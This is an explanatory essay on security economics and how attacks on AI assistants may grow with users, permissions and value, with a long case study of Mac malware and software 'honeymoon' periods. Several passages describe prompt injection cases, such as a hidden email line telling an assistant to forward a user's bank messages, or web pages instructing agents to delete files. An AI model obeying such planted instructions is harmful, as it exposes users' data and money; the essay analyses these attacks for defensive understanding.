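# How attacks on AI systems grow with deployment and value

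## What does it mean for attacks to grow with deployment?

AI systems, like other software, attract people who try to make them misbehave. Some want money or data, some do it for fun, and others want to find weaknesses before criminals do. Adversarial pressure refers to the number of these attempts on a system, the skill that goes into them, and how long the people behind them persist. This pressure seems likely to rise as a system spreads and gains control over things worth stealing. Whether it does, and whether it rises regularly enough to plan around, are empirical questions that are harder to answer than they may appear.

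Suppose a company gives two hundred of its staff an assistant that summarizes text they paste in. The assistant has no connection to email, the web or anything else, so an outsider who took control of it could only spoil a few summaries. Two years later, the same assistant has four million users, reads and sends their email, and holds their payment cards so that it can book their trains. The underlying model may be harder to fool than it was, but anyone who does fool it can now read private email and spend other people's money, and a trick that works on one user will probably work on many more. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint likewise say that the impact of an attack scales with the AI's privileges.

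### The basic terms

The later version of the assistant is an AI agent, a model that uses tools to do things such as browse, send email, run code or make payments. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as a loop in which software sends the model a prompt, reads the output, runs whatever tool the output calls for, and puts the result into the next prompt. Much of what the tools return comes from the outside world, and a stranger may have written it.

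People attack these systems mostly with words. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override those of the company that built the application. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its price list and sell him a car for a dollar. NIST classifies both as direct prompting attacks because the attacker is the user.

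*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will later read. The attacker needs no access to the system. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like a newsletter, but its last line, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the three latest messages from Anna's bank to a certain address. Anna cannot see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. If the model follows it, the bank's messages go out while Anna reads her summary. NIST attributes the weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and notes that the victim is often the user, who has done nothing wrong.

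In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as the assistant's readiness to act on text in a stranger's email. An exploit is a working method of using that weakness, such as the newsletter once its wording works. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, so that a company can learn about them early. Google runs one that covers its AI products.

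### Attempts, skill, success and loss

"Attacks are rising" can mean several things, and they need not move together. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from an industry consortium, keeps them apart. It counts attempts per year, whether or not they come to anything. It ranks attackers by capability, which covers their time and resources as well as their technical ability. It then asks how probable it is that an attempt succeeds, which depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defence, and how much the victim loses when one does. In simplified form:

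expected yearly loss = attempts per year × probability of success × average loss per success

Skill has no term of its own in this product because it works through the probability of success. (The Open Group calls that probability "vulnerability". Software engineers use the word for the weakness itself, so "success rate" is the safer name.)

Invented figures for an email assistant can illustrate how far the quantities can diverge. They compare its first year on the market with three hypothetical versions of its third year.

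| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $400 | $20,000 |
| Third year, better defences | 50,000 | 0.05% | 25 | $400 | $10,000 |
| Third year, better defences, payment card added | 50,000 | 0.05% | 25 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Third year, same defences, many clumsy newcomers | 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | $400 | $20,000 |

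In the row with better defences, attempts rise fiftyfold but losses halve. A newspaper could report a surge in attacks while the company reported its safest year, and both would be correct. Once the payment card is added, losses are five times as high as they were originally, even though successes are still half what they were. The last row is the most likely to mislead. The success rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, which looks like the result of better defences, but the defences have not changed. The same fifty skilled attempts succeed, and the rate falls only because 49,000 hopeless attempts have been added to the total.

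Adversarial pressure consists of attackers' attempts, skill and persistence. Whether attacks succeed, and how much is lost, depends on both the pressure and the defence. Some laboratory tests fix the pressure in advance and measure how well a model resists it. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan attacked a model with an automated tool it had trained to imitate the "high levels of adversarial pressure" that a capable attacker might exert in practice. An attack counted as a success if it achieved the objective the testers had assigned. Such a test doesn't measure how often people attack the model outside the laboratory.

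A success rate also means little unless we know how many tries it covers. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence understates their chances.

### Time, users and value

As the assistant in the opening example went from trial to mass-market product, both its deployment maturity and the value at stake grew. Deployment maturity is how far the assistant has moved from trial to routine use. It covers the assistant's age, its number of users, and the permissions and connections the company has granted it. The value at stake is what an attacker could gain by taking the assistant over, whether money, data, computing power, access to other systems or influence over what users believe. Permissions are part of deployment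 maturity, but they also affect the value at stake. When the assistant gets the payment card, for example, the value at stake jumps, even though the product is only a day older and has no more users.

Time, users and value could each increase the pressure from attacks in a different way. Over time, attackers can study a product and share methods, but the developer can also fix weaknesses, so age alone could raise or lower the pressure. For users and value, the Open Group's scheme helps by splitting the number of attempts into how often attackers come into contact with a target and how likely they are to act once they do. More users mean more contact, since an assistant will encounter a web page with hidden instructions far more often if millions of people use it to browse. Value affects the decision to act, which according to the Open Group depends on the perceived gain, the expected effort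 and the risk of getting caught. An attacker who wants money has reason to act only when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

An attacker's gain is separate from the victim's loss. Google describes web pages containing commands that would try to delete every file on the user's machine if an AI assistant ran them. The user's loss could be severe, while whoever wrote the page would earn nothing.

Most successful products gain users and value as they age, so a rise in attacks on one product doesn't show which of the three caused it. Products with many users but little value, or the reverse, are more informative. A homework helper may have ten million users but hold nothing more valuable than their essays, while an investment firm's agent may have ten users and authority over a very large account. The investment firm should expect more attacks than the homework company if value drives attacks,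 and fewer if exposure does.

### Who attacks

The answer also depends on who is attacking. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides attacks on internet users by how their cost grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as phishing email, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, each further victim takes about as much effort as the last.

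A mass attacker relies on scalable attacks. He uses one method on many victims and needs to profit on average, counting the failures. *Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Hidden instructions on a web page suit a mass attacker because he writes them once and they can reach every assistant that visits. He should care about how many users a product has and how much the typical user is worth to him. His weakness is that, as Herley observes, an attack that reaches millions is hard to miss and alerts both defenders and rival criminals.

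A targeted attacker puts a lot of effort into each victim, so she can reach only a few. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that to make up for this, she needs value that is both visible and concentrated in a few people. A million more ordinary users would hardly interest her, but she might be very interested to learn that a company's treasurer lets an AI assistant approve invoices. Her goal may also be something other than money. The paper treats financial attacks separately because a thief must still turn access into cash, which is often the hardest part, whereas someone who wants a celebrity's messages needs only the access.

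Researchers have other incentives. *Summon a Demon and Bind it (2023)*, an interview study of people who try to break language models, found that they were motivated mostly by curiosity, enjoyment and concern about harm, and that most did it on their own time. The participants share their methods openly, and the study acknowledges that they would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal, so its findings don't cover criminals. For this group, novelty and reputation matter more than the contents of anyone's account, and bounty payments may matter too. Researchers may therefore be most active in a product's first weeks, when there is least to steal. Pranksters want an audience. Google's example is a web page with an invisible instruction that tells visiting assistants to change their tone of voice.

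Some people who plant instructions fit none of these types. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes website owners who do it to protect their content, detect bots or improve their own reputation. An owner who tells an assistant to recommend their products over a competitor's is working against the assistant's user, but one who asks AI systems to leave their articles alone is closer to defending their own work. Both kinds of instruction would probably become more common as more AI agents visit websites, even if those agents had no money to steal. Counts of planted instructions will differ depending on whether they include the defensive ones.

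### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis, in testable form, has three stages. First, people seeking gain rarely attack a newly released system, even though it has weaknesses. (Research on ordinary software studies a related quiet period, the "honeymoon" between a product's release and the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability.) Second, once attacking becomes worthwhile, attempts become more frequent and more skilled. Third, developers block one method of attack and attackers look for another. Neither side wins permanently, and the attacks continue as long as there is something to gain.

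If this hypothesis is right, a product's users, permissions and value at stake should predict attacks better than the date alone. If two similar products are the same age and only one gets a payment card, that one should be attacked more, perhaps after a delay. It would count against the hypothesis if attacks for gain were as frequent on the first day as ever afterwards, or if products of very different value were attacked equally. The last stage is the hardest to refute, because almost any rise and fall in attacks can be read as continuing competition, so it needs a failure condition too. If attempts fell after a round of repairs and stayed low while the value at stake kept growing, the defence would have won, and the hypothesis would be wrong about that product.

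Even a steep and well-documented rise in attacks could have causes other than deployment, such as publicity. Journalists write about famous products, so a well-known assistant will have more reported attacks than an obscure one that is attacked just as often. Records from a company's own systems are therefore a better guide than press reports, although companies choose which records to publish. Publicity can also lead to real attempts, since pranksters and researchers read the news.

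Better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks. An organisation that starts looking for hidden instructions will find some, so its count will rise from zero. It may also find things that are not attacks. When Google searched the web for typical injection phrases, most of the raw matches were harmless text, much of it articles and research papers about prompt injection. A count of raw matches would therefore rise as more people wrote about prompt injection, even if there were no attacks. Running the same unchanged detector over old and new data removes part of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* judges that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks.

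Cheaper attacks are the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from the hypothesis, because both involve a real rise in attempts and differ only in its cause. If software can write and send an attack that once took an expert a week, attempts should increase against everything, including products that have gained no users or permissions in years. Those products are the natural comparison group. Google expects both forces to act at once, with more capable AI systems becoming more valuable targets while automation lowers the cost of attacking them. The two also interact, since lower costs can make an unchanged product worth attacking for the first time.

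## When does attacking a system become worthwhile?

An attacker who works for money has to take in more than he spends. An older model of computer security leaves this out and sets one defender against one adversary who tries every method until something works, so the defender has to block them all. Herley objects that this model cannot describe the internet as a whole. Suppose there are two billion users and two million attackers, which would make criminals about a third as common as software developers. There would still be a thousand users for every attacker, so most people could not have a determined attacker of their own, and attackers would have to choose their targets.

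For those who want money, Herley writes the condition as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, failures included, and C is its cost. The cost includes more than the technical work, because the attacker also has to find suitable victims and turn his access into money.

If attacks were free, the condition would not limit anyone. Herley doubts that they ever are. He argues that free spam would overwhelm all other traffic, and that even a scripted attack needs someone to set it up. But attacks on ERC-8004, a set of public registries on three blockchains where AI agents list themselves and clients rate them, come close to free. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that faking or ruining a reputation there cost a median of 0.3 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated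 fakes, although at most 15% of the agents on any blockchain had a valid listing with a working service. Some of those flags are probably mistaken, since they rest on patterns of behaviour. Even so, people seem willing to manipulate a system with few real customers to cheat when an attempt costs a few cents or less.

### Getting paid and finding victims

Attackers often find it easier to gain access to a system than to make money from it. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password usually needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and forwards the money in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used for only one or two transactions. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions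 of a penny on the dollar. Hijacked computers also reportedly sold cheaply, at $100 to $180 per thousand.

The amount of money an AI agent can access is therefore a poor measure of its value to a thief. An agent that can only order goods to its user's home address is worth little, while one that can send the same amount in cryptocurrency is worth a great deal, because no bank will reverse the payment.

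Attackers find victims most easily when they don't need to choose them, which is an advantage of scalable attacks. Reaching twice as many people with a scalable attack costs far less than twice as much, or C(2N) ≪ 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of reaching N people. Herley judges that most types of attack don't meet this condition, even though the attacks people see every day do.

An attacker who spends effort on each victim has to guess who will repay it. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would work and the attacker could turn the access into more money than the attack cost. Target density is the share of the population that is viable. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is viable and that the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay. If he picked people at random, only 1 attack in 10,000 would. He needs observable signs, such as an occupation or an address, that improve his odds by a factor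 of

(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

so the signs must be about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. If a sign picked out all 100 of them, and wrongly picked out one in 500 of the others, the attacker would go after about 2,100 people and profit from 100, which is roughly the rate he needs. Few real tests are so sharp. Herley's comparison is the mammogram, which comes out positive about 14.5 times as often for women who have cancer as for women who don't.

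The attacker can insist on stronger signs that a target is viable, but then he misses most of the people worth attacking. In one of Herley's examples, where 1 person in 100,000 is viable and 1 attack in 10 must pay, the attacker pursues fewer than 1% of the viable targets. A tenfold fall in the density of viable targets therefore generally causes the attacker more than a tenfold loss, according to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the version of the paper in *Communications of the ACM*. The article suggests that defenders could exploit this by creating phantom bank accounts that look real and waste criminals' time.

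Public information about value makes it easier to find targets worth attacking. The registries that Xiong and colleagues studied list a payment address for each agent and the services it offers. Anyone can look up the balance at an address on a public blockchain, so a thief could identify well-funded agents with little work.

### Why most people escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley point to a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet an estimated less than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a given year. If attackers exploited every weakness, hijackings should be much more common.

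Their explanation is that an attack can work well on some people and still lose money across the population. They return to the customer who uses her dog's name as her bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of them, and that it can find the bank username for 1% of those. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same account, and each can expect a hundredth of the money in it. An attack that seemed certain to yield $100 therefore has an expected yield of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

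A customer with a careless password is safe because most other customers chose something else and the attacker can't tell which ones chose it. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence, unlike one that is only as strong as its weakest link. They draw the odd conclusion that diversity matters more than strength. A population can have many bad habits and suffer little, as long as not too many people share the same one.

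Users of an AI assistant get much less of this protection, because they all rely on the same model. In *Malware and Market Share*, Arce (2016) studies weaknesses in operating systems that all users share, whereas Florêncio and Herley studied the habits of individuals. Fraud checks still help, since a bank can stop a strange payment after an assistant has been fooled. Florêncio and Herley think such checks may be a bank's best investment because they work against every kind of attack.

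### A break-even rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. The attacker pays a fixed cost F to find a weakness and build a method of exploiting it. He then gets N exposures, meaning occasions on which his attack reaches a system that might fall for it. Each exposure costs him c, succeeds with probability s and brings in g if it succeeds. He makes a profit when

N(sg − c) > F

Attacking a system can be worthwhile only if the average attempt earns more than it costs. If a share s of attempts succeed, each success earns g, and each attempt costs c, then sg must exceed c. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the same condition in a model of competing attackers and defenders, and rearranges it to show that attacking becomes unprofitable when the defender blocks a share of attempts greater than 1 − c/g. If a success is worth $200 and an attempt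 costs $1, the defender has to block more than 99.5% of attempts. If an attempt costs one cent, the threshold rises to 99.995%.

The attacker also needs enough exposures to recover the fixed cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a similar "toy economic model", in which an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to build than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. A program with few users can therefore have many vulnerabilities and still not be worth attacking. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that fixed costs also lead attackers to put off building new exploits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026)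 predicts that AI will reduce these costs.

The attacker breaks even after F/(sg − c) exposures. The figures below are invented. In the starting case, F is $50,000, s is 0.1%, g is $200 and c is close to zero, so the attacker earns an average of about 20 cents per exposure.

| | Average earnings per exposure | Exposures needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.20 | 250,000 |
| Gain per success rises to $2,000 | $2.00 | 25,000 |
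| Success rate falls to 0.01% | $0.02 | 2,500,000 |
| Fixed cost falls to $5,000 | $0.20 | 25,000 |
| Each attempt costs 10 cents | $0.10 | 500,000 |
| Each attempt costs 20 cents | $0.00 | No number is enough |

If a company gives its assistant a payment card and makes the assistant ten times harder to fool in the same release, the threshold stays the same. The last two rows show why Herley is interested in proposals to charge senders a small fee for each email. A fee of ten cents per attempt only doubles the number of exposures the attacker needs, but at twenty cents the attacker can never break even.

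A product with millions of users may generate few exposures if it seldom reads anything written by strangers. Exposures also stop when the developer blocks the method, so the attacker in the starting case needs his 250,000 before then. A developer who notices attacks quickly can therefore make them unprofitable without making the model any harder to fool.

An attacker can also count exposures from several assistants towards N if the same hidden instruction works on all of them. A new assistant with 3,000 users might then be attacked on its first day, because it runs on the same underlying model as a popular one and someone has already worked out the method. The number of users such an assistant has would be a poor guide to when attacks on it begin.

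The rule gives a sharp threshold for one attacker with one method, but attackers differ in skill, and a skilled one may have a much lower F or a higher s. The first attacks on a growing product should come from the people with the lowest costs, well before attacking is worthwhile for the average criminal. The total number of attacks should therefore rise more gradually than the rule implies for any one attacker.

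For a targeted attacker, by contrast, N can be as low as 1. Suppose she spends $5,000 studying a treasurer whose AI assistant can approve invoices, has a one in ten chance of success, and would gain $200,000. Her expected gain from a single attempt is $20,000, which leaves $15,000 to cover any fixed costs.

Even a profitable attack may attract no one if attackers can make more money another way. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a method researchers found for tricking European card terminals into accepting a card without its PIN. Criminals had no reason to use it, because European terminals also accepted American cards that had no PIN protection.

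### A forecast put to the test

That comparison between targets is the basis of a rare attempt to predict when attacks would begin. In the 2000s, criminals wrote malware, or malicious software, almost entirely for Windows. Some people thought Macs were spared because Apple had engineered them well, and others thought it was because they had few users. O'Donnell (2008) took the second view in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* and used game theory to work out how many Macs there would have to be before criminals found them worth attacking.

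His model assumes that all computers are equally valuable to an attacker, that every Windows PC runs antivirus software and that no Mac does. Let m be the Mac's share of all computers and p the share of attacks that the antivirus software detects. An attack on PCs then succeeds on a fraction (1 − p)(1 − m) of all computers, and an attack on Macs succeeds on a fraction m. The two are equally attractive when

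m = (1 − p)(1 − m)

which rearranges to

m = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

O'Donnell assumed that p was 0.8, which gives 0.2/1.2, or about 16.7%. At that point there are five PCs for every Mac, and antivirus software protects four of the five. The value of a computer cancels out because it is the same on both sides.

A 2009 commentary in SecurityBrief Asia accepted the economic reasoning but called the one-sixth "an arbitrary figure", and noted that O'Donnell himself had acknowledged that other variables could change it. Attacks on Macs did remain rare for some time. In late 2010 the security company Sophos was seeing one or two attacks on Macs a week and tens of thousands a day on Windows PCs, according to Fortune's *Is Mac under a virus attack?* (2011). In May 2011 Krebs on Security (2011) reported on a kit for building Mac malware, which its seller marketed as the first of its kind and which could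 spare buyers part of the fixed cost of an attack.

In April 2012, Flashback, a malicious program that posed as an update to Adobe's Flash player, infected about 700,000 Macs through a flaw in Java that Apple had been slow to patch. Forbes journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Cybercrime Game Theory* (2012) that the Mac's market share was about 11%. Rik Farrow remarked in *Musings* (2012), a column in the computing magazine ;login:, that by O'Donnell's figures Mac users should have been safe for a while longer.

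O'Donnell told Greenberg that antivirus software had improved more than he had expected. Better protection on PCs makes Macs relatively more attractive and so lowers the threshold. To get a threshold of 11%, p has to be about 0.875. That may look like a small correction to 0.8, but the model depends on the attacks that get through, and these have fallen from 20% to 12.5%, a drop of more than a third. The threshold is very sensitive to p in this range:

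| Share of attacks detected on PCs | Mac share at which attackers switch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 87.5% | 11.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

The last two detection rates are roughly the worst and best results in a March 2012 antivirus test that Greenberg cites. He put 93% into the equation, got a threshold of 6.5% market share, and noted that Apple had passed it years earlier. He took this as an explanation of Flashback, but it doesn't explain why criminals mostly ignored the Mac in the years between. A detection rate of 99.7% makes this even harder to explain, because the threshold drops to 0.3%, and Macs had almost certainly held more of the market than that all along.

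Choosing p after an outbreak would not make the forecast valid. The threshold falls from 50% to zero as p rises from 0 to 1, so some value of p will fit an outbreak at any share below half. The model would need a detection rate measured beforehand on the malware that criminals were actually using.

The Mac's share was uncertain too. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put it at roughly 7% worldwide and more than 10% in the US. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cited counts of visits to popular websites in early 2011 that put it between 11.7% and 17.6% in the US, Canada and several European countries. O'Donnell's original forecast looks about right if the share was 17.6%, but misses by more than half if it was 7%.

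The model omits some factors that would have delayed attacks. O'Donnell admitted to Greenberg that he had ignored the effort of switching, such as the time criminals need to learn a new operating system. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Stefan Savage on the tools, markets and shared knowledge that had developed around Windows malware and gave criminals a reason to keep targeting Windows. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure added that there was no real market in Mac malware, so attackers had to build their own tools. In the break-even rule, these factors raise F for the first attackers to target a system and lower it for those who follow.

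Competition, by contrast, would have lowered the threshold. O'Donnell's criminals compare the two platforms as if they had no rivals, but Florêncio and Herley point out that attackers collide. A gang that shares infected PCs with many rivals might do better with fewer Macs that nobody else has touched, and this could be true well below 16.7%. Criminals also don't all have to switch at once. Greenberg reports Kaspersky figures in which Mac malware climbed steadily from almost nothing in 2003 to around 250 instances in April 2012. That is closer to the gradual rise we would expect if attackers had different costs than to a sudden switch.

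Flashback also may not have been profitable. Its operators made money by showing advertisements on infected machines. Symantec, another antivirus company, calculated that in three weeks they displayed more than 10 million ads, got about 400,000 clicks and earned $14,000. They had installed the advertising component on only about 10,000 of the more than 600,000 infected Macs, and Symantec estimated that the whole network could have earned millions of dollars a year. But they apparently never collected even the $14,000, because they couldn't complete the checks that advertising networks require before paying. The most famous attack on Macs therefore seems to have failed at the stage Herley considers hardest. Criminals act on what they expect to earn, and they can be wrong, so an outbreak doesn't prove that a target has become profitable.

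Arce instead criticises O'Donnell for taking market share as given. Users may leave a platform that is under attack, which makes it less attractive to attackers. Arce's own model lets users and attackers respond to each other. In equilibrium, the ratio of the two platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so a platform on which attacks are a quarter as likely to succeed would have twice its rival's share. The feedback is plausible, and it could matter for an AI product whose users can switch easily. The formula is much less convincing, because people choose computers for many reasons besides security. Arce gives Windows about 91% of the PC market in 2016 and the Mac 7.5%, a ratio of about 12. On his formula, an attack on a Mac would have to be almost 150 times as likely to succeed as one on Windows.

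O'Donnell was right about the direction. *The Mac Malware of 2025* (Wardle, 2026) describes Mac malware as growing more common and more capable as the Mac's market share rises, and cites an estimate that the share grew by 60% in three years. The most common new type steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Its developers usually sell it to separate teams that distribute it, which spreads the fixed cost of development over many buyers. Market share is therefore not the only thing that changed. Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to turn into money than a hijacked search page, and criminals no longer have to write their own tools. The break-even rule would predict more attacks from either of these changes, even if the Mac's market share had stayed the same.

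The Mac episode is a reason for AI developers not to announce that attacks will start at a particular number of users. Developers can measure some of the quantities, such as exposures and perhaps the success rate, but they mostly can't see the attacker's fixed costs or other opportunities. The rule is more useful for estimating how a change to a product would move the threshold, even when the developer doesn't know where the threshold is. For example, if adding payments raises the attacker's gain per success tenfold and nothing else changes, the threshold will fall about tenfold.

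### Attackers who don't need a profit

O'Donnell conceded to Greenberg that his model leaves out targeted attacks, and that an Iranian centrifuge's control system is worth far more to an attacker than "Grandma's PC". A state that wants to damage a centrifuge doesn't need to sell anything afterwards. Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups, often working for governments, that pursue a chosen target for a long time.

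The Mac's small market share did not protect its users from targeted attacks. Farrow describes SabPub, a program from about the same time as Flashback, whose operators spied on selected Mac users by emailing them links or Microsoft Office documents that installed it. An attacker who wanted to read one particular Mac owner's files would have cared little whether Macs made up 11% of the market or 2%.

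A lower success rate can make a target more attractive to someone who wants to impress other experts, whereas in the break-even rule it always makes a target less attractive. TUAW points out that the Mac's reputation for safety made it a more prestigious target for researchers, who broke into Macs at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011 and won large cash prizes.

Vandals, pranksters and activists may get what they want as soon as they break into a system. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank. Herley, the paper's author, thinks anyone trying to make money from the break-in would have been disappointed, but these attackers still spent several hours getting in. Similarly, an activist who wants to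 embarrass a company may see the company's loss as a gain, and a prankster can hide a sentence in a web page with so little effort that almost any amusement makes it worthwhile.

The inequality could still cover such attackers if g stood for satisfaction or strategic advantage, but outsiders can't measure either, so the rule would no longer predict anything. Herley leaves open the research question of which targets are most at risk from attacks that aren't about money. An AI assistant with forty users in a foreign ministry could face a capable adversary on its first day. So could a famous company's newest chatbot, even if it holds nothing worth stealing, because an attacker may want to share screenshots of it misbehaving.

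## Does new software get a quiet period before attacks begin?

Attackers like these have no reason to wait, but the hypothesis is that people who attack for gain mostly leave a new system alone at first. AI agents are too new to have much history on this, while ordinary software has decades of it. Most of that history is a record of when someone published a vulnerability, so it tests the hypothesis only indirectly.

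Many vulnerabilities in new software appear only when someone deliberately gives the program strange input, so how soon they are found depends on who is looking and how hard they try. Ordinary bugs turn up in normal use. Users run into the most obvious ones within weeks, the developer fixes them, and the remaining bugs take longer and longer to find. If security flaws followed the same pattern, as software engineers would expect, attackers would have their easiest time just after release and there would be no quiet period.

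*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) divides the life of a vulnerability into seven events. Birth is when a product containing the flaw goes into use. Discovery and disclosure follow, always in that order. Correction, publicity and scripting can then come in any order. Scripting is when someone automates the exploit so that people with little skill can use it. Death is when few vulnerable systems remain or attackers lose interest. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, still builds on this scheme. The finder of a flaw may tell nobody, so discovery often goes unseen, and studies of the quiet period usually measure the time from release to disclosure.

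### 700 releases

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) matched the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. They included only vulnerabilities for which someone had demonstrated a practical exploit. They used two public databases and over 200,000 security bulletins to date each one to the day a recognised source first made it public.

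For each release they looked at the first four disclosures. Their main measure compares the wait for the first vulnerability with the gap between the first and the second:

honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first disclosure) ÷ (days from first to second disclosure)

If a browser's first vulnerability became public after 90 days and its second 60 days later, the ratio would be 90/60, or 1.5. The wait itself ranged from one day to more than three years. The ratio puts such different products on the same scale by dividing each release's first wait by its own second wait.

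The wait was longer than the gap in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. The median wait was 110 days. The median ratio of wait to gap was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases alone. The gaps between later disclosures tended to keep shrinking, but less sharply.

Open-source releases had a median wait of 115 days, compared with 98 for closed-source ones, so public access to code evidently doesn't make people familiar with it. The median ratios for the two groups, 1.23 and 1.48, are both below the overall median of 1.54, which is puzzling because a combined median normally falls between the medians of its parts. Only 21 releases are missing from the split, probably too few to explain this, so 1.54 is best treated as approximate.

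### Old flaws in new releases

In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability disclosed in a release also affected earlier versions. Clark and colleagues argue that these flaws can't have been very easy to find, or someone would have found them in the version where they originated. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was new to the release as when it was inherited from an earlier version. They conclude that "familiarity shortens the honeymoon", and that reusing code is riskier than engineers tend to think, because attackers have had years to study it.

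The 77% should be compared with the share of the code that was old, though. A new version usually consists mostly of old code, so most of its flaws would be old even if nobody had studied that code. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) made this comparison for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. After seven and a half years, at least 61% of its code was unchanged since the start of the study, and 62% of the vulnerabilities reported over that time had been there from the start. The old code therefore had almost exactly its proportional share of the reported vulnerabilities. Clark and colleagues couldn't make the same comparison for closed-source products, so the higher ratio for new flaws is better evidence for the effect of familiarity than the 77%.

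Releases whose first vulnerability was an old flaw also tended to have a honeymoon. In 62% of them, the same share as overall, the time from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. Familiarity has a harder time explaining this, because attackers who already knew the code should have needed less time to find the first flaw.

Some releases had no quiet period because they were open to a vulnerability that was already public. Windows 7, for example, was vulnerable to several Windows XP viruses on the day Microsoft released it. Clark and colleagues put such cases at about 21%, and at 34% for closed-source software. (Their table gives these as shares of first vulnerabilities, but their text describes them as shares of inherited ones.) Including these cases lowers the median wait from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0. A typical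 release therefore had a quiet period only if its developer had dealt with publicly known flaws.

### Testing the result

We would also expect a ratio of 1.0 if nothing changed after release. Suppose that vulnerabilities become public at random but at a constant average rate. The wait for the first and the gap between the first and second then follow the same distribution, so the wait is longer half the time and the median ratio is 1. This holds even if the rate differs between products. The study's 62% and 1.54 are therefore moderately above the 50% and 1 we would expect with no change. We would see about the same figures as the study if disclosures became 50% to 60% more frequent after the first one.

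Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 700 releases were independent, a constant rate would give about 350 long waits, and 431 or more would occur less than once in a hundred million trials. The releases aren't independent, because one flaw in shared code can be the first vulnerability in several versions. If only the 38 products counted as separate observations, a share of 62% would occur by chance about one time in ten. But Clark and colleagues report a median ratio above 1 in nearly every product, which would be very surprising without a real pattern. The pattern was less consistent across years than across products. The share of long waits was 71% for 2002, but 50% for 2001 and 49% for 2004.

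A more serious problem is that vulnerabilities come in clusters. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, notes that programmers repeat their mistakes, so someone who finds one flaw can often find others like it. Reports spike when researchers discover a new class of flaw, and vendors and researchers also publish several vulnerabilities at once. Clustering shortens the gap between the first and second vulnerabilities but not the wait for the first, so software can appear to have a honeymoon even if people search equally hard from the first day.

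To calculate how much clustering it would take, suppose people discover vulnerabilities at a constant rate, but one in five first vulnerabilities has a companion that becomes public almost immediately.

| | Releases with a longer first wait | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 50% | 1.00 |
| Constant rate, one in five with a companion | 60% | 1.67 |
| Rate rises by 60% after the first disclosure | 62% | 1.60 |
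| Clark and colleagues | 62% | 1.54 |

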